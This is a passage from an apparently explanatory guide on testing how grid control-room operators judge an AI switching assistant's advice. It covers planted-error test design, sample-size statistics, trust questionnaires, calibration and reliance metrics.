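If a supervisor has to confirm each switching action, the evaluators should test the operator and supervisor together, since the second check is part of the defence. This halves the sample, because 16 people become eight pairs.

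Participants should receive the same training as future users but should not rehearse the test scenarios. The NRC wants this training to continue until performance is stable. Otherwise the evaluators will measure how quickly people learn the software along with how well they judge its advice.

### Scenarios

The NRC warns against filling a test with scenarios that are likely to turn out well, are easy to run on the simulator or resemble textbook accidents. It wants a sample that covers normal operation, equipment failures and emergencies, with high workload, sudden changes in workload and, where possible, fatigue. For the switching assistant, this means testing in calm weather and storms, on day and night shifts, and with several lines out for repair.

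Each scenario needs a script that specifies the starting state of the network, the time of every event and the conditions for stopping. It should also include the answers to be given by anyone the operator may phone. Otherwise, the person playing a neighbouring control centre might volunteer to one operator, but not another, that line D is out of service. Any resulting difference in performance would then come from the test rather than from whether each operator thought to ask.

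Simulators tend to leave out the cost of caution. The NRC lists the absence of conflict between productivity and safety as a possible limitation of a test. An operator who rejects advice in a simulator does not have to justify spending €20,000 on a power station that turned out not to be needed. To make rejection less comfortable, someone playing the shift supervisor could question expensive decisions.

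Evaluators should pilot the whole procedure with people who will not take part in the test. A pilot can show, for example, that operators finish too early or have no evidence that would let them detect a planted error.

### Planted errors

The NRC recommends testing people in situations designed to provoke human error, to see whether they can recover. Planting errors in the AI's advice applies the same idea. A good test includes several kinds of planted error, because operators may catch one kind and miss another.

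| Kind of error | Example for the switching assistant | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible but wrong advice | The action relieves line B but would overload line D if another line failed | Whether operators check effects elsewhere on the grid |
| Right action with a wrong reason | The action is safe, but the AI blames rising wind when a generator failure caused the problem | Whether operators examine the explanation |
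| Stale data | The AI uses a breaker position that is 20 minutes old | Whether operators notice outdated inputs |
| Situation outside the training data | Two substations are out of service at once, which never happened in the AI's training data, and the AI proposes an unsafe action | Whether operators know the tool's limits |
| Missed event | The AI gives no warning of an overload | Whether operators keep monitoring for themselves |

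Different kinds of AI error should not all go into one acceptance rate. When the AI recommends the right action for the wrong reason, an operator who accepts it has made a good decision, so evaluators need to ask separately whether the operator noticed the mistake. When the AI misses an event, there is no advice to accept, so evaluators should measure whether and when the operator finds the problem. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, likewise examined incorrect advice as a trigger of automation bias and, separately, missing advice as a sign of complacency.

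The best source of planted errors is the AI itself. Evaluators can run it on thousands of stored cases and select its real mistakes, along with the explanations and confidence levels it produced. If someone writes an error by hand, operators may recognize it as planted because it looks different from the AI's usual output. If the AI makes too few suitable mistakes, evaluators can corrupt an input, such as a breaker position, and use the wrong advice the AI produces.

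Operators must also be able to discover each error from their screens, their procedures or a phone call. Otherwise, they could reject the advice only by luck. Errors that operators cannot detect still matter for safety, but the developer has to prevent them.

### How often to plant them

In the earlier example, only ten of the AI's 1,200 recommendations a year would endanger the grid. At that rate, operators would have to review 3,480 recommendations to face 29 dangerous errors, which would take 870 shifts at four recommendations each. So the error rate in a test has to be much higher than in real life.

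If the share of wrong recommendations in the test is too high, operators will become unusually suspicious. An operator who finds that every third recommendation is wrong will start checking all of them, which few people would keep up for a year with a tool that is nearly always right. The test will then underestimate how often operators accept wrong advice. It will probably also overestimate how often they reject right advice, so the assistant will look both safer and less useful than it is.

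*How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) found that participants rated an AI's performance lower when it missed people more often. Its ratings were about 95 with perfect detection, but only about 70 when it missed people who were barely visible. The experiments measured opinions rather than decisions, but they suggest that even understandable errors could change how operators treat the rest of the AI's advice.

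A reasonable compromise might be to plant one error in every ten recommendations, at irregular intervals and after a long run of correct advice. The first error deserves separate analysis. Wickens and colleagues looked at the first failure after people had repeatedly seen the automation work properly, which is close to the situation on a real shift. After that failure, the operator knows the automation can fail, so each operator can provide this most realistic measurement only once.

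### Deception and debriefing

Planting errors involves deception, because evaluators present advice they know to be wrong as if it were the AI's normal output. Evaluators can limit the deception by telling operators, before they agree to take part, that some scenarios will contain errors, but not which ones or how many. This warning will make operators somewhat more careful. Announcing the exact number would distort the results more, because an operator who had found all the errors could stop looking.

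Evaluators should never plant errors in live operations, because an operator who accepted one could cause a blackout.

The test can also harm operators' careers. An employer might use a list of the AI errors each operator accepted to decide on promotion or discipline, and in a small control room, removing the names will not make the list anonymous. But the employer also has a legitimate safety interest in knowing whether an operator repeatedly accepts dangerous advice. It is best to agree in writing before the test how the results will be used, for example that poor results will lead to more training and not to punishment.

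After the test, operators need an accurate picture of the AI. Someone who saw planted errors in one recommendation in 10 may go back to work believing the real tool is wrong that often, when its actual rate is one in 20. A good debriefing gives the real rate, identifies each planted error and explains how operators could have spotted it. But if the first crew learns all the details on Monday, the crew that takes the test on Thursday may hear about them. The evaluators could give the real error rate immediately and explain the individual cases once everyone has finished. If any operator is due to use the live tool before then, a full explanation should take priority over keeping the scenarios secret.

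### Showing the advice at once or after an initial decision

In a *one-step* test, the operator sees the advice together with the problem and makes a single decision. In a *two-step* test, the operator records an initial decision, then sees the advice and makes a final decision.

Suppose an operator accepts four of ten errors planted in the AI's advice. A one-step test, which records only the operator's decision after seeing the advice, would show a 40% acceptance rate. A two-step test, which also records the operator's decision beforehand, might show that the operator had already chosen the same dangerous action in three of those four cases, so the AI changed only one decision for the worse. That would be a stronger reason to improve the operator's training than to redesign the assistant.

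Recording an initial decision has the disadvantage of changing how operators work. They have to analyze the problem themselves and can compare the AI's answer with their own, whereas on a normal shift they might look at the AI's proposal first and search only for reasons to agree with it. Having committed to a decision, they may also be reluctant to change it when the AI is right. A two-step test could therefore underestimate both the harm done by wrong advice and the benefit of right advice. It also takes longer, so it is unsuitable for an emergency in which the operator has five minutes to act.

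If the control room plans to require operators to make an initial decision on real shifts, a two-step test is the realistic choice. Otherwise, the evaluators could use one-step scenarios to check the limit on accepted errors and separate two-step scenarios to find out how the advice changes decisions. They could also give the one-step scenarios to comparable operators without AI. This would show how often such operators make the same mistakes, but not whether the AI changed a particular person's mind.

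### Conditions and order

To measure whether the AI improves decisions, evaluators need to compare it with the tools operators use now. If the same operators work both with and without the AI, differences in skill matter less. But no operator should see the same problem twice, so evaluators need two sets of scenarios that are equally difficult and different enough that operators won't recognize problems from one set in the other.

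Practice can easily distort this comparison. Imagine that operators make 10 percentage points more correct decisions in their second session simply because they know the simulator better, and that the AI adds 5 points. If everyone works without the AI first, the AI will appear to add 15 points. If everyone uses it first, it will appear to reduce performance by 5. *Counterbalancing* means giving half the operators each order. The average of 15 and −5 is 5, which is the right answer. With eight operators and two sets of scenarios, X and Y, the plan could look like this:

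| Operators | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Set X without AI | Set Y with AI |
| 3 and 4 | Set Y without AI | Set X with AI |
| 5 and 6 | Set X with AI | Set Y without AI |
| 7 and 8 | Set Y with AI | Set X without AI |

Counterbalancing works only if the order affects both conditions equally. If operators learn a new way of relieving overloads from the AI, those who use the AI first will still know that method in their second session, without the AI, and the AI's benefit will look smaller than it is. Comparing only the first sessions avoids this problem but uses only half the data.

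When there are more scenarios than a crew has time for, each crew can do some of them. O'Hara and Wachtel recommend giving every crew a representative range, so that no crew looks good just because its scenarios were easy. The NRC advises against assigning scenarios at random unless there are many crews. With only three crews, chance could easily give one of them most of the hard scenarios.

Operators also learn about the errors as the test goes on. If they accept 30% of the planted errors in the first third of the test and 5% in the last third, the average depends mostly on how long the test lasted. The early figure is probably the better guide to a normal shift. Spreading the sessions over several weeks and varying the errors may slow this learning.

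The people running the test can also give answers away. An observer who knows that a recommendation is wrong may lean forward or start writing just as the operator reads it. O'Hara and Wachtel suggest using a double-blind procedure where possible, so that neither the participants nor the people dealing with them know what to expect. In a control room simulator, someone has to know the script, but that person can sit in another room.

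### How many trials

O'Hara and Wachtel argue that evaluators should presume performance to be unacceptable until the data show otherwise. If they presumed it acceptable, a small and noisy test would favour approval, because such a test would seldom produce enough evidence to prove a problem.

Suppose operators face 20 planted errors and accept none. This does not prove that they never would. If the true acceptance rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no acceptances in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

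*p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>*

With no failures in 20 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 14%, which is too high to support a limit of 10%. Supporting a rate below 10% takes 29 trials without a failure, and supporting a rate below 5% takes 59. Evaluators who want to allow for an occasional failure need more trials, and they have to fix the number of trials and the number of failures allowed in advance.

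| Accepted errors allowed | Trials needed to support a rate below 10% | Trials needed to support a rate below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 |

A developer with a good product may prefer to pay for a longer test, because operators would be more likely to pass it. If operators really accept 2% of dangerous errors, well under the 10% limit, they have only a 56% chance of getting through 29 trials without a failure. They would pass the 46-trial test 77% of the time and the 61-trial test 88% of the time.

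All of these figures assume independent trials, but trials by the same operator are not independent. Someone who accepts one bad recommendation without checking is more likely to accept the next. The *intraclass correlation*, written ρ, measures how alike one person's results are compared with those of different people. It is 0 if knowing who made a decision tells the evaluators nothing about the result, and 1 if each person always does the same thing. When each operator completes *m* trials, the effective number of independent trials is approximately:

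*effective trials = total trials / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)*

If eight operators each complete ten trials and the intraclass correlation is 0.2, the 80 trials provide about as much information as 29 independent trials (80 divided by 2.8). If there were no acceptances, the test would support the claim that the acceptance rate is below about 10%. With 80 independent trials, the same result would support a rate below 4%.

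Adding trials for the same operators soon stops helping. At this correlation, eight operators can never provide more information than 40 independent trials, however many they complete. Recruiting more operators works much better. If 24 operators complete four trials each, the total rises only from 80 trials to 96, but the effective number doubles to 60, enough to support a rate below 5%.

If nobody accepts an error, the test provides no information about how much operators differ, so the evaluators have to assume a value for the correlation or take it from an earlier study. They should also repeat the calculation with other plausible values. For the 80 trials, the upper bound would be about 7% at a correlation of 0.1 and 16% at 0.4.

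Responses also cluster by error. If all eight operators see the same ten planted errors, the test covers only ten different mistakes by the AI, and these may happen to be easy ones. A better design uses many errors and shows each to a few operators. Eight operators provide only eight observations of how people respond to the first error they see. Even if all eight reject theirs, the upper bound on the rate of accepting a first error is 31%.

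### When the whole staff is a handful of people

Some control rooms will never have 24 operators to test. But if the eight people in the example are the only ones who will use the assistant, the evaluators don't have to worry that they picked unusually careful people. The 80 trials then count as roughly 80 for estimating the average acceptance rate of these eight operators, and no acceptances in those trials would support a rate below 4%.

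This narrower conclusion applies only to these people, to errors like those in the test and to similar working conditions, so new operators would need to take the test too. It is also weak evidence about any one person. An operator who rejects all ten planted errors could still have a true rate of accepting such errors as high as 26%.

A small control room can build up evidence by including a few planted errors in its regular simulator training. It can pool these trials as long as the AI, its display and the test conditions stay the same. For the pilot, it could borrow operators from a neighbouring company or ask retired colleagues to take part, to save its own staff for the main test.

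Measuring how close operators come to failing also provides more information from each trial. When a sample is too small for statistical tests, O'Hara and Wachtel recommend comparing the observed variation with the criterion to see whether the margin is large enough. In the switching example, operators have to reject bad advice by 14:00. A group that always does so between 13:40 and 13:45 has the same perfect record as one whose rejections range from 13:35 to 13:59, but the second group is much more likely to be late on a bad day.

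### NuScale's nuclear control room

Integrated system validation can take a lot of work and involve few people. NuScale, an American reactor company, wanted to run 12 small reactors from one control room with only six licensed operators. In August 2016, two crews each completed three demanding scenarios to test this staffing plan, Nuclear Engineering International reported. To validate the whole control room later, NuScale (2020) used three crews and 12 full-scope scenarios.

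The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering* review of the design describes the 22 people selected for this validation. Nine had held licences at commercial nuclear plants, eight had worked at such plants without a licence or served in the nuclear navy, and five had engineering degrees but no operating experience. They received nine weeks of classroom training and ten weeks on the simulator. NRC staff accepted them as representative because they met the usual standards for operator licence applicants.

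Crews completed the most important human actions in no more than 28% of the time available. Measures of workload and situation awareness were consistent with this good performance. The crews made several errors, but none had safety consequences.

The NRC's reviewers were less comfortable with the size of the test. NuScale's plan required at least two crews per scenario, and the reviewers questioned whether this could show that performance would be acceptable in the real plant. They cited guidance in *Integrated System Validation* (O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues, 1997) that using more crews gives more confidence but makes a test harder, slower and more expensive. They noted no apparent *errors of commission* (wrong actions, as opposed to omitted ones), but added that such a small test was unlikely to reveal any.

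Accepting dangerous advice is the failure that matters most for an AI assistant, but it is an error of commission, which a test of this size would be weak at detecting. If three crews each worked through 12 scenarios, each with one planted error, and rejected all 36 errors, the upper bound on their acceptance rate would still be about 23% at a correlation of 0.2. An evaluator could instead test more operators on a part-task simulator, where planted errors are cheaper to run, and use the full simulator to check whether crews still catch such errors when alarms are sounding and the phone is ringing.

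## Measuring the trust operators report

Evaluators can also ask the operators who take the test how far they trust the AI. The answers can help explain why operators accepted or rejected the bad switching action, and suggest whether they are likely to use the tool at all after the test. They do not show whether anyone rejected the action.

### The main questionnaires

Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, found 16 kinds of self-report measure in research on automation. The most common was a scale that researchers had made up for their own study, often with a single question, which makes it hard to compare studies. The better-known alternatives are questionnaires by Jiun-Yin Jian and colleagues (2000), Maria Madsen and Shirley Gregor (2000) and Moritz Körber (2019), the Trust in Automated Systems Test (TOAST), and the S-TIAS, a short form of Jian's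 questionnaire.

| Questionnaire | Items | What it asks about | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jian | 12 | Distrust (5 items) and trust (7 items) | After a block of scenarios or at the end |
| Madsen and Gregor | 25 | Understandability, technical competence, reliability, personal attachment and faith (5 items each) | At the end |
| Körber | 19 | Reliability and competence, understanding, familiarity, the developers' intentions and trust, among other things | At the end |
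| TOAST | 9 | Understanding of the system, and its performance | After a block of scenarios or at the end |
| S-TIAS | 3 | Confidence, reliability and trust | Repeatedly, during pauses |

Jian's questionnaire is by far the most widely used. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) built it from words related to trust and distrust, as they describe in the original report, *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English helped select words, 120 students rated how closely 96 words were related to trust or distrust, and 30 students compared pairs of words. The researchers then grouped similar words and wrote a statement for each group. For example, "deception", "lie" and "phony" contributed to the statement "The system is deceptive". Respondents rate each statement from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely).

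Nobody used an automated system in these studies, and Jian and colleagues called for experiments to validate the result. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025) says its expert reviewers could not tell whether the developers had tested the finished statements or only the words.

Later evidence for Jian's questionnaire is more encouraging. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025), 540 people read descriptions of AI systems such as a self-driving car or an assistant for choosing a phone plan. Systems that performed well or behaved with integrity scored clearly higher on the questionnaire. The researchers then made a shorter scale, the S-TIAS, from three of the best-performing items, which ask how confident people are in the AI, how reliable they find it and how far they can trust it. In two further studies with 362 people, these three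 items also distinguished good systems from bad ones, and they predicted people's intention to use the AI about as well as all 12 items did. But the participants were members of the public reading about imaginary systems, so anyone using the scale in a control room still has to check whether the scores mean the same thing for trained operators.

The longer questionnaires are useful mainly for their sub-scales. Madsen and Gregor designed theirs for AI decision aids. An operator who scores high on its faith sub-scale but low on understandability is worth following up with, even if their average across all 25 items is ordinary. Körber's questionnaire is in German and has an English translation, which could help a company with control rooms in more than one country. TOAST's developers checked its structure and compared it with existing trust measures.

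Two short additions can make any of these measures easier to interpret. Before operators see the AI, evaluators can ask how readily they trust machines in general. In McGrath and colleagues' studies, this tendency was mostly associated with higher trust in the particular system, so a group that happens to include several people who readily trust machines could make one display look better than another. Evaluators can also ask how confident operators are in doing the task themselves. Kohn and colleagues describe research suggesting that people rely on automation when they trust it more than their own ability. An experienced operator may therefore give the AI 5 out of 7 for trust and still prefer to work out the switching alone.

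### Upward bias and the problem of distrust

Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, found that Jian's questionnaire skews answers toward positive ratings. At least 100 reports had used it unaltered. If a developer announces an average of 5 out of 7, part of that score may therefore come from the questionnaire itself. Comparisons, for example between two displays or between calm weather and storms, are safer as long as the wording stays the same and the bias affects both sets of ratings about equally.

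Jian and colleagues also treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale, because students' ratings of how words related to trust and to distrust had a correlation of about −0.95, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Many researchers therefore reverse the five distrust answers, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and average all 12 items. But a correlation between the meanings of words does not show that an operator who trusts a tool more must distrust it less.

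In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) tested whether trust and distrust are opposite ends of one scale. Their 1,485 participants each watched videos of a chatbot and an automated car, one working well and the other failing. The correlation between trust and distrust was only −0.70, and a statistical model with two factors fitted the answers better than one with a single factor. The researchers advise against combining trust and distrust into an overall score.

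Two operators with very different attitudes can get the same overall score. For example, an operator who has barely used the switching assistant might average 3 on the trust items and 2 on the distrust items. Another, who has used it for a year, likes it in calm weather and has learned to be wary of it in storms, might average 6 on trust and 6.2 on distrust. Once the distrust items are reversed, both get an overall score of 4.25. The first operator needs experience with the tool, but the second may already have the right attitude.

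McGrath and colleagues found the same two groups of items but still consider the overall score a suitable measure of trust, because answers to all 12 items correlate well with one another. Both teams acknowledge that the split may come from how people respond to negatively worded statements. Since the same 12 answers can be scored either way, it makes sense to report trust and distrust separately and let readers combine them if they wish.

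*Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) warns that changing parts of a validated questionnaire can easily undermine its validation. Evaluators who reword items for a control room, or drop those that sound odd to engineers, should pilot the new version.

### Comparing trust with the AI's success rate

A high average trust score is the wrong target because the AI is more reliable in some situations than in others. In Scharowski and colleagues' experiment, people rated their trust in a working chatbot at 4.6 out of 7 and their trust in a faulty one, which maintained that 50 is bigger than 5,000, at 2.0. Raising the second score would have raised the average but left users worse off. Likewise, training that teaches operators where the switching assistant fails is a success even if their average trust drops.

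Questionnaire scores also have no natural equivalent in the AI's performance. Nobody can say whether 5.2 out of 7 is too much trust in a system that is right 95% of the time. Evaluators can get around this by asking operators to estimate the success rate directly: "Out of 100 recommendations in a storm, how many would be right?" For each class of situation, they then calculate:

*gap = operators' estimate − AI's actual success rate*

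A positive gap means that operators overestimate the AI. Suppose an AI weaker than the one in the earlier example is right 95% of the time in normal operation and 60% of the time during storms. Operators estimate 90% and 88%. With the same mix of 1,000 recommendations in normal operation and 200 in storms, the results are:

| Situation | AI's success rate | Operators' estimate | Gap in percentage points |
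|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 95% | 90% | −5 |
| Storms | 60% | 88% | +28 |
| All recommendations | 89.2% | 89.7% | +0.5 |

Operators slightly underestimate the AI on ordinary days and greatly overestimate it in storms, when mistakes are most common. Pooling the two situations hides this and makes calibration look almost perfect. Operators' estimates fall by only two points from ordinary days to storms, while the AI's success rate falls by 35. This is the lack of resolution that Lee and See described. The remedy is to teach operators that the AI is less reliable in storms, since a general warning to trust it less would make them underestimate it even more on ordinary days.

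Averaging across people can hide errors too. If the true figure for storms is 60% and two operators estimate 40% and 80%, their average is exactly right, but each is wrong by 20 points. Evaluators should therefore calculate each operator's gap and also report the average absolute gap.

The AI's actual success rate needs to be measured over enough cases for a useful comparison with operators' estimates. If the AI was right in 120 of 200 storm cases, its true rate is probably between about 53% and 67%, so operators who estimate 88% are probably overestimating it by at least 21 points. If it was right in 12 of 20, the range is about 36% to 81%, and the overestimate could be from 7 to 52 points.

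Evaluators also have to specify whether they are asking about the live tool or the AI's performance in the test session. After a session with many planted errors, operators who answer honestly may describe the session instead of the live tool. One solution is to ask about the live tool before the session and compare the answers with its real record, then ask about the session afterwards and compare those answers with the error rate in the test. If a briefing has just told operators the success rate, their estimates will mostly show whether they paid attention to the briefing.

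Operators should be able to recognize the classes at the time. "Storm" is usable, but "cases in which the AI's forecast turned out wrong" is not. Even an accurate estimate is only a belief about competence, and Kohn and colleagues caution against using such beliefs as the sole measure of trust, which also depends on what is at stake. An operator may also know that 40% of storm recommendations are wrong without knowing which ones.

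### Trust during a session

A questionnaire at the end of a session records the trust operators feel at that point. *An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference* notes that such ratings can miss rapid changes and can be distorted by memory and the outcome of the task. Repeated ratings better show how trust changes during the session.

In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people each completed 40 trials of recognizing an image they had seen before. In each trial, they gave an answer, saw an automated aid's recommendation, answered again and rated their trust. The ratings depended on whether people's own answers were right as well as on whether the aid was. People lost more trust after the aid failed if their final answer was also wrong (*outcome bias*), and gained more trust after it succeeded if they had been wrong themselves (a *contrast effect*).

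Outcome bias matters on a power grid because bad decisions usually have no visible consequences. If a simulator shows line D tripping a minute after the operator accepts a bad recommendation, trust may fall sharply. On a real shift, line D would probably stay in service, and the operator might trust the AI as much as before. Evaluators who want to know how trust develops in practice should give operators only the feedback they would get at work, at least until the debriefing.

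Wang, Hou and colleagues (2024), summarizing earlier research in *Eye-Tracking Characteristics*, report that trust at any moment depends heavily on trust just before, changes more after bad experiences than good ones, and tends to settle as people keep using the same system. Even small errors that do not affect overall performance can reduce reported trust, according to *Building Trust in Highly Automated and Autonomous Vehicles* (2023). There is also evidence that people who know a system's limits in advance lose much less trust when it errs. Evaluators can therefore test training by comparing how operators who have and have not learned about the AI's weaknesses react to its errors.

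To measure how an operator's trust responds to the AI's first error, evaluators need a rating shortly before the error, another soon after and several more later. Suppose an operator rates trust from 0 to 100 after every five recommendations. The rating is 80 before the first error and 50 after it, then climbs to 58, 65 and 70 as the AI gives 15 correct recommendations. Trust fell by 30 points and then rose by 20, recovering two-thirds of the loss. A single rating of 70 at the end would not have shown the fall or the recovery.

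An operator whose trust rating stays at 80 after the AI makes an error may have forgiven the error or may never have noticed it, so evaluators need to ask which. A fast recovery in trust can also be unwarranted. If the AI made its mistake because two substations were out of service at once, and it still cannot handle that situation, trust should recover for ordinary recommendations but stay low for double outages. Evaluators can check this by collecting separate ratings for the two situations.

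Kohn and colleagues discuss a proposal to summarize trust ratings from a session as the *area under the trust curve*, which covers the whole session and compares trust with the AI's reliability. This measure is useful for comparing groups, but a graph of the ratings shows more clearly when trust fell.

Kohn and colleagues point out that frequent questions interrupt the task and can make people perform worse. The questions may also remind operators that the AI's trustworthiness is in doubt. The three S-TIAS items fit into a natural pause, such as the end of a scenario. For more frequent measurement, operators can press a button to indicate whether their trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same. It would be sensible to let some operators work without these questions, to see whether asking changes their decisions.

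### Skin conductance, brain activity and eye movements

Physiological measurements could track trust continuously without interrupting operators. They might also distinguish between those who behave alike. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* points out that two people may both rely on an AI although only one considers it trustworthy.

Physiological signals are hard to interpret. Kohn and colleagues link skin conductance and heart rate to perceived risk as well as to trust. An operator's palms may sweat because line A has just failed, whatever the AI recommends, and evaluators most want to measure trust at the most stressful moments. Research on trust and brain activity is still limited. *Neural Correlates of Trust in Automation* found only eleven studies that met its criteria, which included manipulating trust and reporting where in the brain activity changed.

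Eye tracking is easier to set up and closer to the operator's work. Wang and colleagues had participants monitor a simulated map of aircraft and other targets and decide whether to accept an AI's alerts. The AI's reliability was 50%, 70%, 80% or 90%, and participants filled in a trust scale after every six decisions. The researchers trained a machine learning model to infer from eye movements whether a person trusted the AI too much, too little or about the right amount. They report that the model was effective, and that the durations of fixations (when the eye rests on something) and saccades (jumps between fixations) were among the most informative features.

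The eye-tracking method is far from ready to measure trust in control rooms. The analysis covered ten people aged 19 to 28, all recruited from a university. The model learned from their questionnaire answers, and a second model estimated their trust between questionnaires, so any fault in the questionnaire carries over into the eye-tracking result. Participants also knew the AI's reliability level before each session, which operators facing a new storm would not.

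Eye tracking can be useful without inferring trust, because it can show whether an operator looked at the loading of line D before accepting the switching action. An operator who never looked could not have detected the overload on that screen, though the reason for not looking might be trust, haste or poor screen design. Collecting the other signals is hard to justify, because a control room would have to record its staff's bodies all day for data that nobody can yet interpret with confidence.

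### What trust scores can predict

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) argue that measuring trust does not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. A trust score describes a general attitude to the system, while appropriate reliance depends on telling right advice from wrong in each case. An operator who trusts an accurate AI will accept a lot of good advice, but the score does not show what the operator will do when the advice is bad. Kohn and colleagues likewise found that self-reports and behaviour are correlated but do not match well.

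Of the 22 studies behind this criticism that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices. *Understanding Is Key*, which examines trust in a real automation system, explains that such results may not carry over to professionals because novices know little about the field, have weaker incentives and spend too little time with the system for some aspects of trust to develop. A trained grid operator's distrust might be better informed than a novice's, so evaluations should test how operators' trust relates to their decisions rather than assume that it predicts them.

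There is better evidence that trust scores predict whether people will use a tool at all. In McGrath and colleagues' first two studies, statistical models that included trust explained more than 70% of the variation in people's intention to use the AI, and in the first study trust was the only significant predictor in the final model. However, participants reported their trust and their intentions in one sitting, and nobody observed what they did later. Dorton and Stanley (2023), in *Evidence-Based List of Exploratory Questions for Artificial Intelligence Trust Engineering (ELATE)*, a report from the US research organization MITRE, add that people work around or refuse tools they do not trust, however well the tools perform. Low trust in a control room is therefore an early warning that operators may ignore good advice or stop using the software.

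A change in trust can also point to a fault that performance figures miss. Dorton and Stanley used interviews, earlier studies and a public database to collect incidents in which people gained or lost trust in AI. In one incident, a new version of a tool no longer displayed the raw data, which angered users who had relied on small signals in that data to see what the AI was missing. A questionnaire would have shown only that trust had dropped, but asking why would have led the developers to the missing display. A short interview is therefore worthwhile after any low or sharply changed score.

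Trust scores can also help explain a failed test. If operators knew how often the AI fails but still accepted too many planted errors, evaluators should look for a cause other than trust, such as the lack of a practical way to check the advice.

### The 2026 criticism of calibration

Benk and Sokol (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*. They accept calibrated trust as a useful goal for *small-world* decisions, in which the options, possible outcomes and objective are well defined, but think researchers have misapplied it to *large-world* decisions, in which some of these are unknown or unknowable.

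In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in the trail as a thunderstorm approaches. An AI recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The hiker was justified in trusting the AI's answer, but the length of the path was perhaps the wrong thing to ask about. Waiting, turning back or calling someone more experienced might have been better than taking either path.

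Benk and Sokol argue that calibration requires someone to know which answers are correct, a fixed standard of trustworthiness, and a fixed set of goals and options. In large-world decisions, the AI may change what the user wants or considers. They would also have AI help people work out their goals and alternatives, and whether to delegate the choice to an AI at all.

Benk and Sokol discuss objections to their view. One is that people will go on judging decisions by outcomes, because it is hard to call a decision good when it ends in a head injury. Other researchers think that calibration only needs a better mathematical basis, and have proposed one that compares users with an ideal decision-maker. Benk and Sokol reply that this works only when someone has already defined the problem.

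The criticism applies to some control-room decisions more than others. Engineers can simulate a switching action and check whether the AI was right that it would bring line B down to 92%, so this is close to a small-world question. The gap calculation remains sound for such questions. Choosing whether to switch now, start the power station or wait an hour for a better wind forecast is a larger question, which may involve a neighbour's plans and how much risk the company is willing to take. An operator who knows the AI's success rate to the percentage point could still overlook a better option after seeing its proposal.

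Many of these larger questions will arise in cases on which the experts disagreed before the test. These cases cannot count toward a pass or fail, but evaluators can still run some of them and ask operators what they were trying to achieve, which alternatives they considered and why they did or did not follow the AI. If operators name fewer alternatives with the AI than without it, the tool may be narrowing their thinking, even if their trust in it is well calibrated.

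## Measuring reliance on right and wrong advice

Evaluators measure reliance by recording operators' decisions and comparing them with the right answers. Asking operators how much they rely on the AI is a poor substitute. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI followed its advice more often, but their reports explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they did so.

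### An operator and 100 recommendations

Most reliance metrics come from experiments in which each case has two possible answers and only one is right. Suppose an operator decides in each of 100 cases whether to carry out a switching action or leave the grid as it is. In this two-step test, the operator decides once before seeing the AI's advice and again after seeing it. The AI is right in 80 cases and wrong in 20.

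In the 80 cases where the AI is right, the operator starts with the right answer in 60 and keeps it. In the other 20, the operator starts with the wrong answer and switches to the AI's answer in 14. In the 20 cases where the AI is wrong, the operator starts with the right answer in 12, keeps it in 9 and switches to the AI's answer in 3. In the other 8, the operator starts with the same wrong answer as the AI and keeps it.

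The initial decision, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations:

| Initial decision | AI's advice | Final decision | Cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 60 | The AI confirmed a right answer |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | The operator dropped a right answer that the AI had confirmed |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 14 | The AI corrected the operator |
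| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 6 | The operator ignored a correction |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 9 | The operator resisted bad advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 3 | The AI misled the operator |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | The operator corrected a mistake that the AI shared |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 8 | The AI confirmed a wrong answer |

### The basic formulas

Researchers combine these counts into several metrics. The switch rate, RAIR and RSR require an initial decision, but the others also work in a one-step test.

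| Metric | Formula | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final decisions that match the advice / all decisions | 85/100 = 85% |
| Switch rate | Changes to the AI's answer / initial disagreements with the AI | 17/32 = 53% |
| Over-reliance | Wrong advice accepted / all wrong advice | 11/20 = 55% |
| Under-reliance | Right advice rejected / all right advice | 6/80 = 7.5% |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Wrong initial decisions corrected after right advice / wrong initial decisions followed by right advice | 14/20 = 0.70 |
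| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | Right initial decisions kept despite wrong advice / right initial decisions followed by wrong advice | 9/12 = 0.75 |
| Final accuracy | Right final decisions / all decisions | 83/100 = 83% |

The agreement rate is a poor measure of whether the operator relied on the AI appropriately. A perfect operator would accept the 80 right recommendations and reject the 20 wrong ones, so their agreement rate would be 80%, lower than this operator's 85%. Someone who accepted all 20 wrong recommendations and 65 of the right ones would also reach 85%, but would make only 65 right decisions. The switch rate has the same weakness because it counts changes from right to wrong the same as changes from wrong to right.

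Final accuracy can also mislead. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) shows that two groups can be equally accurate while relying on the AI in very different ways. For example, a second operator who rejected 17 of the 20 wrong recommendations and 14 of the 80 right ones would also be right 83 times, but would have accepted only 3 wrong ones, compared with 11 for the first operator.

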